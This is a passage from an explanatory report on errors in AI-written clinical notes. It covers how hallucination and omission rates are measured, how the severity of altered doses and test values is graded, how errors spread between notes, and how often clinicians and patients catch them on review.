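where *n* is the number of sentences in the note. At 1.47% per sentence, this gives 14% of notes with 10 sentences, 26% of notes with 20 and 45% of notes with 40. A vendor could accurately advertise an error rate below 1.5% for a product that puts a hallucination in a quarter of its notes.

Asgari and colleagues' two rates also have different denominators. The hallucination rate (1.47%) is a share of the sentences in the note, while the omission rate (3.45%) is a share of the sentences spoken in the consultation. At these rates, a 20-sentence note from a consultation with 150 spoken sentences would on average contain 0.3 hallucinated sentences (20 × 1.47%) and omit 5.2 spoken ones (150 × 3.45%). Omissions would be almost 18 times as common as hallucinations in this example, though the published omission rate is only about twice the hallucination rate.

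The formula tends to overestimate the share of notes with an error because errors cluster. A confusing conversation or a poor recording can produce several errors in one note. If errors fell at random, Biro's 2.9 errors per draft would affect 94% of drafts, but the actual share was 70%. Fox and colleagues' 265 distinct errors would affect 37% of notes, but the actual share was 31%.

The same formula works for critical values if *p* is the chance that a value is altered and *n* is the number of values in the note:

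| Share of values altered | Note with 5 values | Note with 20 values | Note with 50 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% of notes | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |

A note from a follow-up visit for a sore throat might contain five critical values, while a discharge summary after a long hospital stay could easily contain fifty. A scribe with the same accuracy per value would be nearly ten times as likely to produce a flawed document on the ward. Comparing error rates per note would therefore make the ward's product look much worse.

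Reviews often mix error rates that have different denominators. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, so the range probably combines rates per sentence with rates per document. Only two of the 30 studies tested a model on data from outside the institutions that had developed it.

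### Comparisons with notes written by people

Comparing AI drafts with doctors' notes requires error rates for both. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for their consultations, but they describe two studies that compared AI and human notes. Palm and colleagues, writing for a vendor, reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The rate for physicians is high enough that the reviewers, who gave only a yes-or-no answer for each note, may have been counting harmless additions. Reddy and colleagues compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty reviewers, who did not know who had written each note, scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality.

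Physicians also did better in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*. Reviewers rated the correctness of handoff notes, which emergency doctors pass to the next team, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's notes averaged 4.52 and the physicians' notes averaged 4.90. The model's notes received the top score in 98 of 150 ratings, compared with 136 of 150 for the physicians' notes. No rating in either group was below 3.

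In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written and clinician-written discharge summaries for 401 newborns in an Indian intensive care unit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI summaries averaged 0.93 for accuracy and the clinicians' summaries averaged 0.75. The AI summaries also contradicted the record less often.

The design of the comparison favoured the AI. GPT-4o mini wrote the AI summaries and scored both the AI's and the clinicians' summaries, and no clinician scored any. Singh and colleagues revised the AI's instructions over 15 rounds to correct omissions, while the clinicians received no such feedback. Conventional software, not the language model, inserted the dates and vital-sign ranges, so the result is better evidence for the whole system than for the model's ability to copy numbers.

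### A range for altered values

Most studies that could have counted altered values did not. Only 2 of the 11 dementia studies reviewed by Adiniaev and colleagues measured how often the models invented information. Among the audits of AI scribes, Fox and colleagues came closest to a separate count by searching for wrong doses and measured values, and their results allow a rough calculation.

The low estimate assumes that the 37 surviving findings contain the same proportion of duplicates as the whole census. They would then represent about 16 separate errors, affecting at most 3% of the 565 notes. The high estimate assumes that all 115 important candidates were real errors in different notes, which would affect 20%. The evidence is therefore compatible with a wrong dose or measured value in about 3% to 20% of drafts. The clean result of Ha and colleagues is consistent with most of that range,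 and Biro's ten wrong outputs also fit it.

Nobody has published the average number of critical values per note. Assuming it was 20, the 565 notes contained about 11,300 critical values, of which about one in 700 was altered by the low estimate and one in 100 by the high estimate. If the average was lower, the rate per value would be higher.

These estimates apply to drafts of simulated consultations in English, before a clinician has corrected them. They leave out values that the first model did not detect, missing values, and most correct values attached to the wrong person or date. They also exclude drug names, for which no audit has enough data to calculate a similar range. Summarizing a long hospital record is a different task, and the rate could be higher or lower.

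The older methods do not look clearly better. The rate of wrong numbers in raw dictation drafts, roughly 4%, is several times the highest estimate for the scribes, and the 0.2% in signed dictated notes is within the range for uncorrected AI drafts. But these figures are not directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues counted every difference, while Fox and colleagues relied on models that had already discarded anything they classified as unimportant.

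## How should the severity of an altered value be classified?

A count of altered values gives them all the same weight, although a wrong home temperature and a wrong insulin dose do not endanger a patient equally. Severity schemes weight errors by harm. Some grade actual harm, which is what the error did to the patient, and others grade potential harm, which is what it could plausibly do if someone acted on it.

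### Grading what happened

Hospitals often classify medication errors with an index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP).

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have led to an error |
| B | An error did not reach the patient |
| C | An error reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring or action to prevent harm |
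| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to or prolonged a hospital stay |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | Death |

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a similar harm scale with fewer grades, from no harm to death.

A wrong dose in a note that nobody has acted on belongs in category A or B, however dangerous the dose. Outcome grades also depend partly on whether other people catch the mistake. In the lawsuit over a discharge summary that listed 80 units of insulin instead of 8, the patient died, which is category I. If a nurse had caught the dose before it was given, the same typing mistake would have been category B.

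Some harm is also hard to trace to a note. If a note understates a diabetic patient's HbA1c and the doctor doesn't change the treatment, damage to the eyes or kidneys may take years to appear. An outcome scale is useful for investigating an incident but of little use for judging a scribe's first 500 drafts.

One solution is to keep the categories of the NCC MERP index but have staff grade the harm an error would probably have caused if nobody had intercepted it. The protocol for a British study of intravenous infusions, *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, reworded the index in this way.

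### Averaging several judges

Dean and Barber's method, published in 1999, can grade an error whose outcome is unknown. Several experienced clinicians independently score each error from 0 (no harm) to 10 (death), and the mean score is its severity. A mean below 3 is minor, 3 to 7 is moderate and above 7 is severe. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes the method as one of few validated tools for grading errors in simulations, where no patient can be harmed. Most tests of AI scribes are also simulations.

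Assunção-Costa, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*, applied the method to 203 errors that observers had recorded as staff gave patients their drugs at a Brazilian university hospital. A doctor, a nurse and two pharmacists scored the errors, and by mean score 18 were minor, 168 moderate and 17 severe. One of the severe errors did no harm. Staff offered warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to the wrong patient, but an observer stepped in before the patient took it. That error would be category B on the NCC MERP index.

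The average score in the Brazilian study was 5.2, compared with 2.7 and 3.1 in two earlier European studies. The Brazilian errors may have been more dangerous, or the judges may have scored them more strictly. Each study had its own judges, so we can't tell which from the scores alone.

A mean can also misrepresent the judges' views. Suppose four judges score a fabricated drug allergy. Two imagine an ambulance crew relying on the note and score it 9, while two imagine a nurse asking the patient again and score it 2. The mean is 5.5, or moderate, although no judge expected moderate harm.

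The choice of grading method also matters. The ECLIPSE researchers had 155 infusion errors graded with both their reworded index and Dean and Barber's method. With each method, about one error in nine was rated as more than minor, but only about seven errors received that rating under both. The rank correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Local staff used the index and outside experts used Dean and Barber's method, so the disagreement may come from the judges as much as from the methods.

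### Adding likelihood

A hazard matrix usually grades a type of error, such as "wrong dose in the plan", instead of a single mistake. Severity runs along one side of the grid and likelihood along the other, and the cell where they meet gives the risk. Manufacturers of health software for the NHS in England assess risk this way under the safety standard DCB0129. Some matrices multiply two ranks from 1 to 5, so an error that could kill but almost never does scores 5 × 1 = 5, the same as a trivial error that happens constantly (1 × 5).

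For an altered dose, the likelihood of harm has several parts:

chance of harm = chance of the error × chance that nobody corrects it × chance that someone acts on it × chance that acting on it does harm

In an invented example, 1 note in 100 contains a wrong dose, and the clinician misses half of those errors on review. One in ten of the missed errors leads to a wrong prescription, and one in ten of those prescriptions harms the patient. That is one harmed patient per 20,000 notes. A clinic that writes 2,000 notes a year would average one case every ten years, while a health system that writes a million would average 50 a year.

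The last two factors are mostly guesswork for AI notes, so a matrix can look more exact than it is. Asking judges to estimate likelihood separately at least makes the guess visible. *Validity and reliability of a method to estimate the potential harm* tested a method for medication errors that accounts for both the likelihood and the degree of harm.

### Major and minor errors

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) initially classified errors as either major or minor. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Two doctors reviewed each sentence, and a clinician with over 20 years of experience settled their disagreements.

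Major errors made up 84 (44%) of the 191 hallucinated sentences and 286 (16.7%) of the 1,712 omitted sentences. A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions. The researchers then assessed the risk of the major errors with a procedure modelled on medical device certification.

Two grades of severity were enough to guide changes to the software. One revision of the model's instructions told it, among other things, to preserve quantities and to list each drug with its dose and frequency. After that revision, major hallucinations across 25 notes fell from 4 to 1, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. The drop in hallucinations could easily be chance, but the drop in omissions is more convincing.

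### The Impact Score

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*. Actors performed eight consultations, averaging about seven minutes, in a simulated British general practice, on problems such as a rash, headaches and memory loss. Between August 2024 and January 2025 the researchers gave the same recordings to seven commercial scribes and compared the notes with human-checked transcripts.

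Four doctors independently scored the severity of each error from 1 to 5, and the mean of their scores is the error's weight, *w*. The linear Impact Score is *w*, and the exponential score is e^*w* − e, where e is about 2.718. Subtracting e gives an irrelevant error (*w* = 1) a score of zero. A scribe's total is the sum of the scores of all its errors.

| Weight | Meaning | Linear score | Exponential score |
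|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not relevant | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Negligible, such as a brand name in place of a generic one | 2 | 4.67 |
| 3 | Changes a detail that may affect diagnosis or treatment | 3 | 17.4 |
| 4 | Changes a crucial detail, delaying diagnosis or affecting treatment | 4 | 51.9 |
| 5 | Could have fatal consequences | 5 | 146 |

A potentially fatal error counts as much as five irrelevant errors on the linear score and about 31 on the exponential score. Draper and colleagues chose the exponential score because a few serious errors may matter more than many small ones. That is reasonable, but no patient data determine how steep the curve should be, and a different curve could rank the scribes differently.

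The severity score also depends on whether the doctors' ratings are averaged before or after the exponential conversion. If two doctors rate an error 5 and two rate it 2, the mean is 3.5, which converts to a score of about 30. Converting each rating first and then averaging would give about 75. Averaging first therefore reduces the influence of the two high ratings.

Every scribe made errors. Of these, 83.8% were omissions, 8.3% were factual inaccuracies and 7.8% were hallucinations. Only 5.3% of omissions had a weight of at least 4, compared with 17.6% of inaccuracies and 18.8% of hallucinations. Even so, omissions made up 60% of all errors at that level, the same pattern that Asgari and colleagues found.

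These percentages match 204 errors, of which 15 had a weight of at least 4: nine omissions, three inaccuracies and three hallucinations. One more serious hallucination would have raised the rate for hallucinations by about six percentage points, so the comparison between error types is fragile.

The scores varied with the consultation as well as the scribe. Most scribes did well on the headache visit, in which the clinician gave a clear diagnosis and plan, and worse on the rash and sleep apnoea visits. A doctor also rated the notes for general quality, such as clarity and organisation. Five of the seven scribes had a median rating of at least 45.5 out of 50, but these ratings correlated only weakly with the Impact Score, so a highly rated note can still contain a dangerous error.

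### Grades from the treating doctor and from a model

Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to grade errors in their own drafts from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent harm). Of 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) had an error graded 4 or 5. An improper dose in the plan received a 4, and a false instruction to continue the current metformin dose received a 5. A false statement that a patient was taking methadone, a strong opioid, received only a 3. The physician who gave that grade knew the patient, but a doctor who later relied on the note might prescribe an opioid dose that is dangerous for someone with no tolerance.

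The researchers combined the grades into a quality score from 0 to 4. Each of four error types could lower a draft's score by at most one point, so a draft with a single grade 5 error would score 3. Only 11 drafts scored below 3. A hospital that monitored only the combined score could miss the errors that the grades were meant to identify.

Fox and colleagues had a language model grade the findings in their census of three scribes. A critical error would plausibly change clinical action or safety, a supporting error would degrade the record without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error would have no plausible consequence. Of 617 graded findings, 476 (77%) were critical, 140 were supporting and one was peripheral. The models had already discarded most of the trivial errors, so these proportions don't reflect the usual mix of scribe errors.

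The same model had also rated the importance of each finding as high, medium or low. It graded 16 of the 21 findings on diabetes test values as critical but rated only 6 of them as highly important. The grader and the errors were the same, so the difference came from the question.

### What makes an altered value dangerous

The size of a change is easy to calculate but can be a misleading measure of severity. The scribe that changed a home temperature from 37°C to 13.7°C made an error of 63%, but no clinician would believe the new value. The change in the HbA1c result from 7.7% to 7.0% was an error of only 9%, but it could hide a need for more treatment. A change to a test result matters most when it crosses a point at which doctors would decide differently.

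Severity also depends on whether the altered value is too high or too low. The note that halved a patient's maximum paracetamol dose to 2,000 mg a day could leave the patient in pain, while doubling the original maximum to 8,000 mg could cause serious liver damage. A lower dose is not always safer, since too little insulin or too little of a drug that prevents clots can also kill.

A drug's safety margin, the gap between a dose that works and a dose that harms, often matters more than the percentage change in the dose. Doubling a dose of cetirizine would probably make an adult drowsy, while doubling a dose of insulin could cause a fatal drop in blood sugar. In the study by Assunção-Costa and colleagues, insulin was involved in 5 of the 17 severe errors, more than any other drug.

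The margin also depends on the patient. The Brazilian judges rated as severe an error in which staff gave a patient a prescribed hydralazine tablet on a dialysis day, despite an instruction to withhold it on those days. A scribe that left "not on dialysis days" out of a note could cause the same mistake even if every number in it was correct.

The plausibility of an altered value affects how likely someone is to catch the error, but not how much harm it does if missed. If a hydroxyzine dose of 25 mg is altered, a pharmacist is more likely to query 250 mg than 50 mg, but a patient who takes 250 mg is in more danger. A severity grade that included plausibility could rank the tenfold error below the twofold one. Plausibility should therefore be assessed as part of likelihood, separately from severity.

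Whether an error can be reversed depends on when someone finds it. Before anyone acts on a wrong value, correcting the note removes the danger. Afterwards, a doctor can stop an unnecessary cream but cannot go back and give a treatment that the patient needed within hours. The NCC MERP index reflects this difference by separating temporary from permanent harm.

### How long the error lasts

A wrong temperature usually matters for a few days, while a wrong allergy can affect prescriptions for years. Clinicians also copy text from one note to the next. A 2010 study by Wrenn and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, found that 54% to 78% of the text in successive hospital notes was duplicated.

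If a wrong value had the same chance *r* of being in each following note, and disappeared for good once a note left it out, the average number of notes containing it would be

1 / (1 − *r*)

An altered value would appear in about two notes at a copying rate of 54%, and in four to five at 78%. The number would be lower if clinicians corrected the value, and could be higher for medication and allergy lists, which may be copied more often than other text. Repetition could also make the error more convincing, since a doctor who sees the same dose in four notes may take them as four separate confirmations.

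In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested whether language models also pass errors along, using the records of 300 hospital admissions. For each record, a model reworded a passage in one note, then produced a second version that also mentioned an unconfirmed diagnosis. Other models read both versions of the record and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

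The main model included the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries nearly always described the diagnosis as a possibility, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries judged that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 reappeared, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The study included no planted doses or test results, so its rates may not apply to them. A wrong dose would also appear without a word such as "possible" to warn the next reader.

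### The same five errors under four schemes

The table assumes that a clinician has signed each note and nobody has acted on it yet. The grades show one way to apply the published definitions, and a real panel might choose different ones.

| Error in the note | NCC MERP, actual harm | Dean and Barber | Asgari and colleagues | Impact Score weight (exponential score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An aspirin allergy that nobody stated, in a patient with chest pain | A or B | Severe | Major | 5 (146) |
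| Oxycodone 5 mg every four hours, without "as needed" | A or B | Moderate | Major | 4 (51.9) |
| HbA1c of 7.0% instead of 7.7% | A | Moderate | Major | 3 (17.4) |
| Paracetamol maximum of 2,000 mg a day instead of 4,000 mg | A or B | Minor | Major | 3 (17.4) |
| Home temperature of 13.7°C instead of 37°C | A | Minor | Minor | 2 (4.67) |

The five errors barely differ in the NCC MERP column because no patient has been harmed. The major/minor scheme grades only the temperature error differently, since all the others could change treatment. The remaining schemes separate the errors more, but their grades depend on the consequences the judges imagine.

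In the census, the model rated the aspirin allergy twice and gave it the highest severity grade both times, since an emergency team that believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

A judge could reasonably give a lower grade because the patient may be able to correct the note, the team may have another drug to use, and the pain may not come from the heart. The answer on the recording was inaudible, so the patient may even be allergic to aspirin.

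If the judges settled on a weight of 4 instead of 5, the exponential score would fall from 146 to 51.9. One judgement about a hypothetical emergency could therefore change a scribe's ranking. A major/minor grade is more stable, because both judges would agree that the error could change treatment.

### How well raters agree

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, doctors independently judged how 138 intercepted prescription errors would have affected the patients. Kappa was 0.75 for haematology, 0.51 for oncology and 0.42 for lung medicine.

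Training can improve agreement. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists graded prescribing errors in children using detailed written guidelines. Before starting, they practised on the same records and discussed their differences. Their kappa for severity was at least 0.76 when they started and 1.0 a year later. The most experienced pharmacist's grades served as the standard, so these figures measure the team's consistency, not whether its grades predicted harm.

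Fox and colleagues report three small blinded checks of their severity scale. In one, a physician who had written the scale graded 20 facts from a test set that covered all three grades. The physician's grades matched the machine grades exactly for 14 facts (70%), with a weighted kappa of 0.63. In the other two, clinicians graded errors from the census, and 16 of 20 and 9 of 12 grades matched.

No disagreement was larger than one grade. The physician's four disagreements in the set of 20 census errors were all upgrades, while the independent clinician's three in the set of 12 were all downgrades. The match rates of 80% and 75% are about what a clinician would get by marking everything critical, since 77% of the census findings were critical. The check with 70% agreement is the better test because its facts were more varied.

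### A simple scale or a detailed one

A two-grade scale is quick to apply and matches the decision of whether an error must be fixed before anyone relies on the note. Detailed grading takes much longer. The independent clinician in the census needed 44 minutes to review 16 items against their notes and transcripts. At that pace, four judges who each graded all 618 findings would need about 113 hours in total.

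A two-grade scale hardly distinguishes between errors in critical values. Altering a critical value could by definition change care, so nearly every such error is major. The scale separates a wrong dose from a misspelled word but puts a halved painkiller dose in the same group as a tenfold insulin overdose. A hospital deciding which error to fix first needs more detail.

Detailed grades lose much of their value when researchers report only the average instead of the number of errors at each grade. Williams and colleagues found that individual errors in AI summaries of emergency visits had a low potential for harm on average, which does not rule out a few dangerous ones. In the chemotherapy study, 81.4% of the intercepted errors would have had no effect, but between four and eight would have killed the patient.

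A shared severity scale would make studies easier to compare only if researchers also reported their results in the same way. *What is the evidence that a pharmacy team working in an acute or emergency department improves outcomes*, a systematic review, found many different severity scales. Three studies used the same scale, but the reviewers could not compare them because some combined the results of the groups with and without the pharmacy team.

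A hospital can use both approaches in sequence. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* (Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that began in May 2026, in which doctors are to check AI-written discharge documents for 200 patients. The doctor first classifies each document as suitable, suitable with minor corrections, or not suitable, and withholds the unsuitable ones. The doctor then records the type and severity of each error.

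A reviewer could first ask whether the error could change care if someone acted on it, then record the original value, the altered value, the drug or test, where the altered value appeared and whether anyone had used it. Recording these facts takes less judgement than assigning a score from 0 to 10, and a researcher who later preferred another scale could use them to regrade the errors.

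## Do clinicians and patients catch these errors when they read the note?

Most deployments of AI scribes rely on the clinician's review before signing as their main safeguard against errors such as a wrong dose. The share of errors that clinicians catch this way varies widely between studies, from about a third to five in six. None of those studies measured altered doses in AI-written notes.

### Checking a draft against memory

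A doctor reviewing a draft usually doesn't have the source on the screen, so they compare the note with what they remember or expect. This works well for events, because a doctor who reads "splint applied" knows whether they put on a splint.

Reviewing the draft is a poor way to catch wrong numbers. Suppose the doctor recommended 25 mg of hydroxyzine and the draft lists 50 mg. The doctor sometimes prescribes 50 mg, perhaps to the previous patient, and seeing that dose in the draft makes it easier to believe they recommended it this time. Several hours and fifteen patients later, they will usually accept it as correct. A better test would be to ask the doctor for the dose before showing the draft, so that they have to recall it without a prompt.

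Omissions are even harder to catch. O'Kane and colleagues point out that the reviewer has to notice that something is missing, such as the words "as needed", rather than correct something on the page.

Experience with a good scribe can also make reviewers less careful. The audits' low estimate is that about 3% of drafts contain a wrong dose or measured value, so a doctor who signs 100 notes a week would see about 97 in which these values are right, and may stop checking them closely. *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report v2*, the UK medicines regulator's report on its programme for testing medical AI, warns that users may scrutinise a consistently accurate system less over time, and that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control.

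If doctors catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, the signed notes might be no more accurate. Suppose an update cuts wrong doses from 6 to 3 per 100 drafts, but doctors who used to catch two thirds of them now catch one third. The signed notes would contain two wrong doses per 100 both before and after the update.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians trained in using AI. Half received error-free diagnostic recommendations from a language model and half received flawed ones. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, and the statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

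The trial was about diagnosis, so it doesn't show how often readers catch errors in notes. Checking a dose may be harder in one respect, because a physician can compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's symptoms but can't use medical knowledge to tell whether the doctor said 25 or 50.

### Experiments with wrong drafts

The closest experiment used replies to patients' messages rather than clinical notes. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. According to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the experiment, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one physician dealt with all four.

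At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts, which makes at least 52 misses. The average miss rate of two thirds implies about 53 in total, so the four errors were almost equally hard to catch, and the result doesn't come from one unusually subtle error.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, although most had just sent at least two faulty replies.

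Physicians could catch errors more or less often in replies to messages than in visit notes. The physicians in this experiment had not just spoken to the patient, so they had no recent conversation to check the draft against. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, compared with 5.3% of drafts with a serious error in Taylor's pilot, and people may look harder when errors are frequent. The experiment covered wrong facts and harmful omissions in general, so it gives no separate catch rate for numbers.

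Doctors did better in a test at a large hospital in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, took an hour's break, then edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. An audit of the 50 drafts found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

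The test made errors easier to catch than they usually are in practice. The physicians had written up every case shortly before they saw the draft, whereas a doctor with a scribe usually has only the draft. The invented item was also a treatment, which is easier to check against the facts of a case than one digit in a dose. Since there was only one such item, five out of six is weak evidence of how often physicians catch errors in general.

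The drafts also left out six items. Of the 36 notes that the physicians had written by hand for the same cases, 21 (58%) left them out too. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were unimportant. It also suggests that reviewers are unlikely to notice omissions they would have made themselves.

The physicians' edited notes were closer to the AI drafts than to the notes they had written themselves, with text overlap scores of 0.83 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Editing mainly shortened the drafts. Median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Three other physicians, who did not know which notes were which, rated the edited notes as more correct than the notes written without AI, but no more correct than the unedited drafts.

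### What edits can show

Hospitals can see how much doctors change the drafts that software writes, and a clinic might use this as a sign of careful review. Taylor and colleagues report the vendor's editing data for 960 notes from the pilot at the University of California, Davis. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

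An unedited note may have been correct from the start. In the same pilot, physicians found no problem in about two thirds of the drafts they rated, so some notes should need no changes. A heavily edited note may still have the wrong dose. Correcting 250 mg to 25 mg in a 400-word note changes one word, or 0.25% of the text, while the median edit would change about 36 words. A doctor could change that many words for style without looking at the medication line.

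The editing data are more useful for tracking one doctor over time. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the share of notes that doctors leave unedited. If a doctor who used to change 10% of the words now changes 1%, either the software has improved or the doctor has stopped reading closely. A manager could tell which by comparing a few signed notes with their recordings.

### What makes a second check independent

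Hospitals have long used double checks for the most dangerous drugs, with two nurses verifying the patient and the drug details before one of them gives the dose. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that error rates are lower with double checking than with single checking. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the second check was independent. The analysis itself linked double checking to a 30% lower risk of missed antibiotic doses, but other differences in care may account for part of that difference.

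*Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, an older review, describes a hospital in Victoria that let one nurse check drugs that two nurses had previously been required to check. Staff reported four errors in seven months of single checking and five in the same months of the previous year. These counts were too small to detect even a large difference, and they depended on nurses noticing and reporting their own mistakes.

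*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip the procedure, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones. In a primed check, the first nurse might ask, "This is 5 units, isn't it?" and the second agrees. Both nurses sign the form, so the paperwork looks the same as for an independent check. The review lists barriers including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. A doctor signing notes at the end of a clinic faces several of the same pressures.

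The effect of priming can be worked out. Suppose each of two checkers misses an error with probability *m*. The chance that both miss it is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one checker's misses have no bearing on the other's, and 1 if both always miss the same errors.

| How far the checkers miss the same errors | Caught by at least one, if each misses two thirds | Caught by at least one, if each misses half |
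|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*r* = 0) | 56% | 75% |
| Partly (*r* = 0.5) | 44% | 63% |
| Completely (*r* = 1) | 33% | 50% |

The second checker adds nothing in the last row. A primed check falls somewhere between the first and last rows, but a hospital that only counts signatures cannot tell where.

To keep *r* low, the second checker must get the value from the source before seeing the draft. A colleague who listens to the recording, writes down "hydroxyzine 25 mg" and only then opens the note will see the difference if the note has 50 mg. The source must also predate the error, so a misheard dose has to be checked against the recording, not the transcript. Two doctors who both read the finished note are not independent checkers, however careful they are, because they start from the same wrong number.

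In the usual review before signing, one doctor reads the draft and then checks it against memory, which the draft can influence. Software that links each line of the note to the matching part of the recording could improve this review if the doctor follows the links.

Reading back is an independent check that takes a few seconds. When a laboratory phones a ward with a potassium result, the nurse writes it down and reads it back from the paper, and the caller compares what they hear with the original result on their screen. This catches a misheard or miswritten number, but not a result read from the wrong patient's row.

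A clinic could use a similar read-back with a scribe. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison in which products took about a minute to draft the note of a 15-minute consultation, fast enough for a doctor to read the medication lines aloud before the patient leaves. The patient knows which drugs they already take, and the doctor still remembers what they recommended. This suggestion is based on how read-back works, and its effect on scribe errors would need testing.

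### Patients who read their notes

Some patients already check their notes or letters, which they can read online. For *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), Healthwatch, England's statutory patient watchdog, collected views from the public in England through a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and, separately, 44 stories that people chose to send in. It heard several accounts of patients noticing errors that their clinicians had missed. In one, a patient who worked in healthcare spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary and eventually had it corrected.

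The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives further cases from the same watchdog:

- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the damage.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
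- A note recorded that the doctor had told the patient to continue Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

If these accounts are accurate, wrong drugs and diagnoses have passed the clinician's review in ordinary NHS care. The simulated audits could not show this because no clinician had signed the notes.

These accounts cannot show how often this happens. Healthwatch started the research after patients had complained about scribe errors, and people with a bad experience are more likely to send in a story. Nobody knows how many notes the 44 people or anyone else had read, so a rate can't be calculated. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 respondents who had attended an appointment in the previous year were not aware of a scribe being used, either because there was none or because nobody told them. These patients might attribute a scribe's error to the doctor, or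 a doctor's typing mistake to software. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do, and one person wrote that their clinic letter was more accurate than before.

The errors in the stories are also the kind that patients can recognise. Someone who has never taken Prozac will notice it in their notes, but may not know whether a new cream should be 0.1% or 1%, and could reasonably assume that the note is right. Patients can also misremember, so a disagreement with the note is a reason to check it, not proof of an error.

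Patients are a useful extra check because they remember the visit independently of the doctor, but only if they read their notes and are able to challenge them. One contributor with a communication disability said the notes did not reflect what they had meant to say, and described GPs as unwilling to meet their needs or unaware of them. Patients whose speech the software handles badly may therefore have more errors to correct and more difficulty getting them corrected. Of the people polled, 69% would feel more comfortable with scribes if clinicians clearly committed to checking the output. Healthwatch wants regulators to set out what checks clinicians must do and how.

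### How much does signing catch?

Supporters of the current arrangement argue that review works and that clinicians need to learn to do it well. In *Logging the hazard* (Healthcare Today, 2026), Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical safety officer at Heidi, which makes an AI scribe, argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. Heidi benefits if the person who signs the note is responsible for its errors, but Cooper's argument should still be judged on its merits.

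Training could well help if it told doctors where to look. Fox and colleagues, drawing on their audit of three scribes, suggest comparing the allergy and medication lists with what people actually said, and checking that the note doesn't present a plan as something already done. They also suggest checking for examinations that could not have taken place, for the patient's correct name and sex, and for the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud. A doctor who compares the medication line with what they said has a better chance of finding a wrong dose than one who reads the whole note to see if it makes sense. General training in AI is a weaker remedy, since the physicians in the automation bias trial had it and still followed bad advice.

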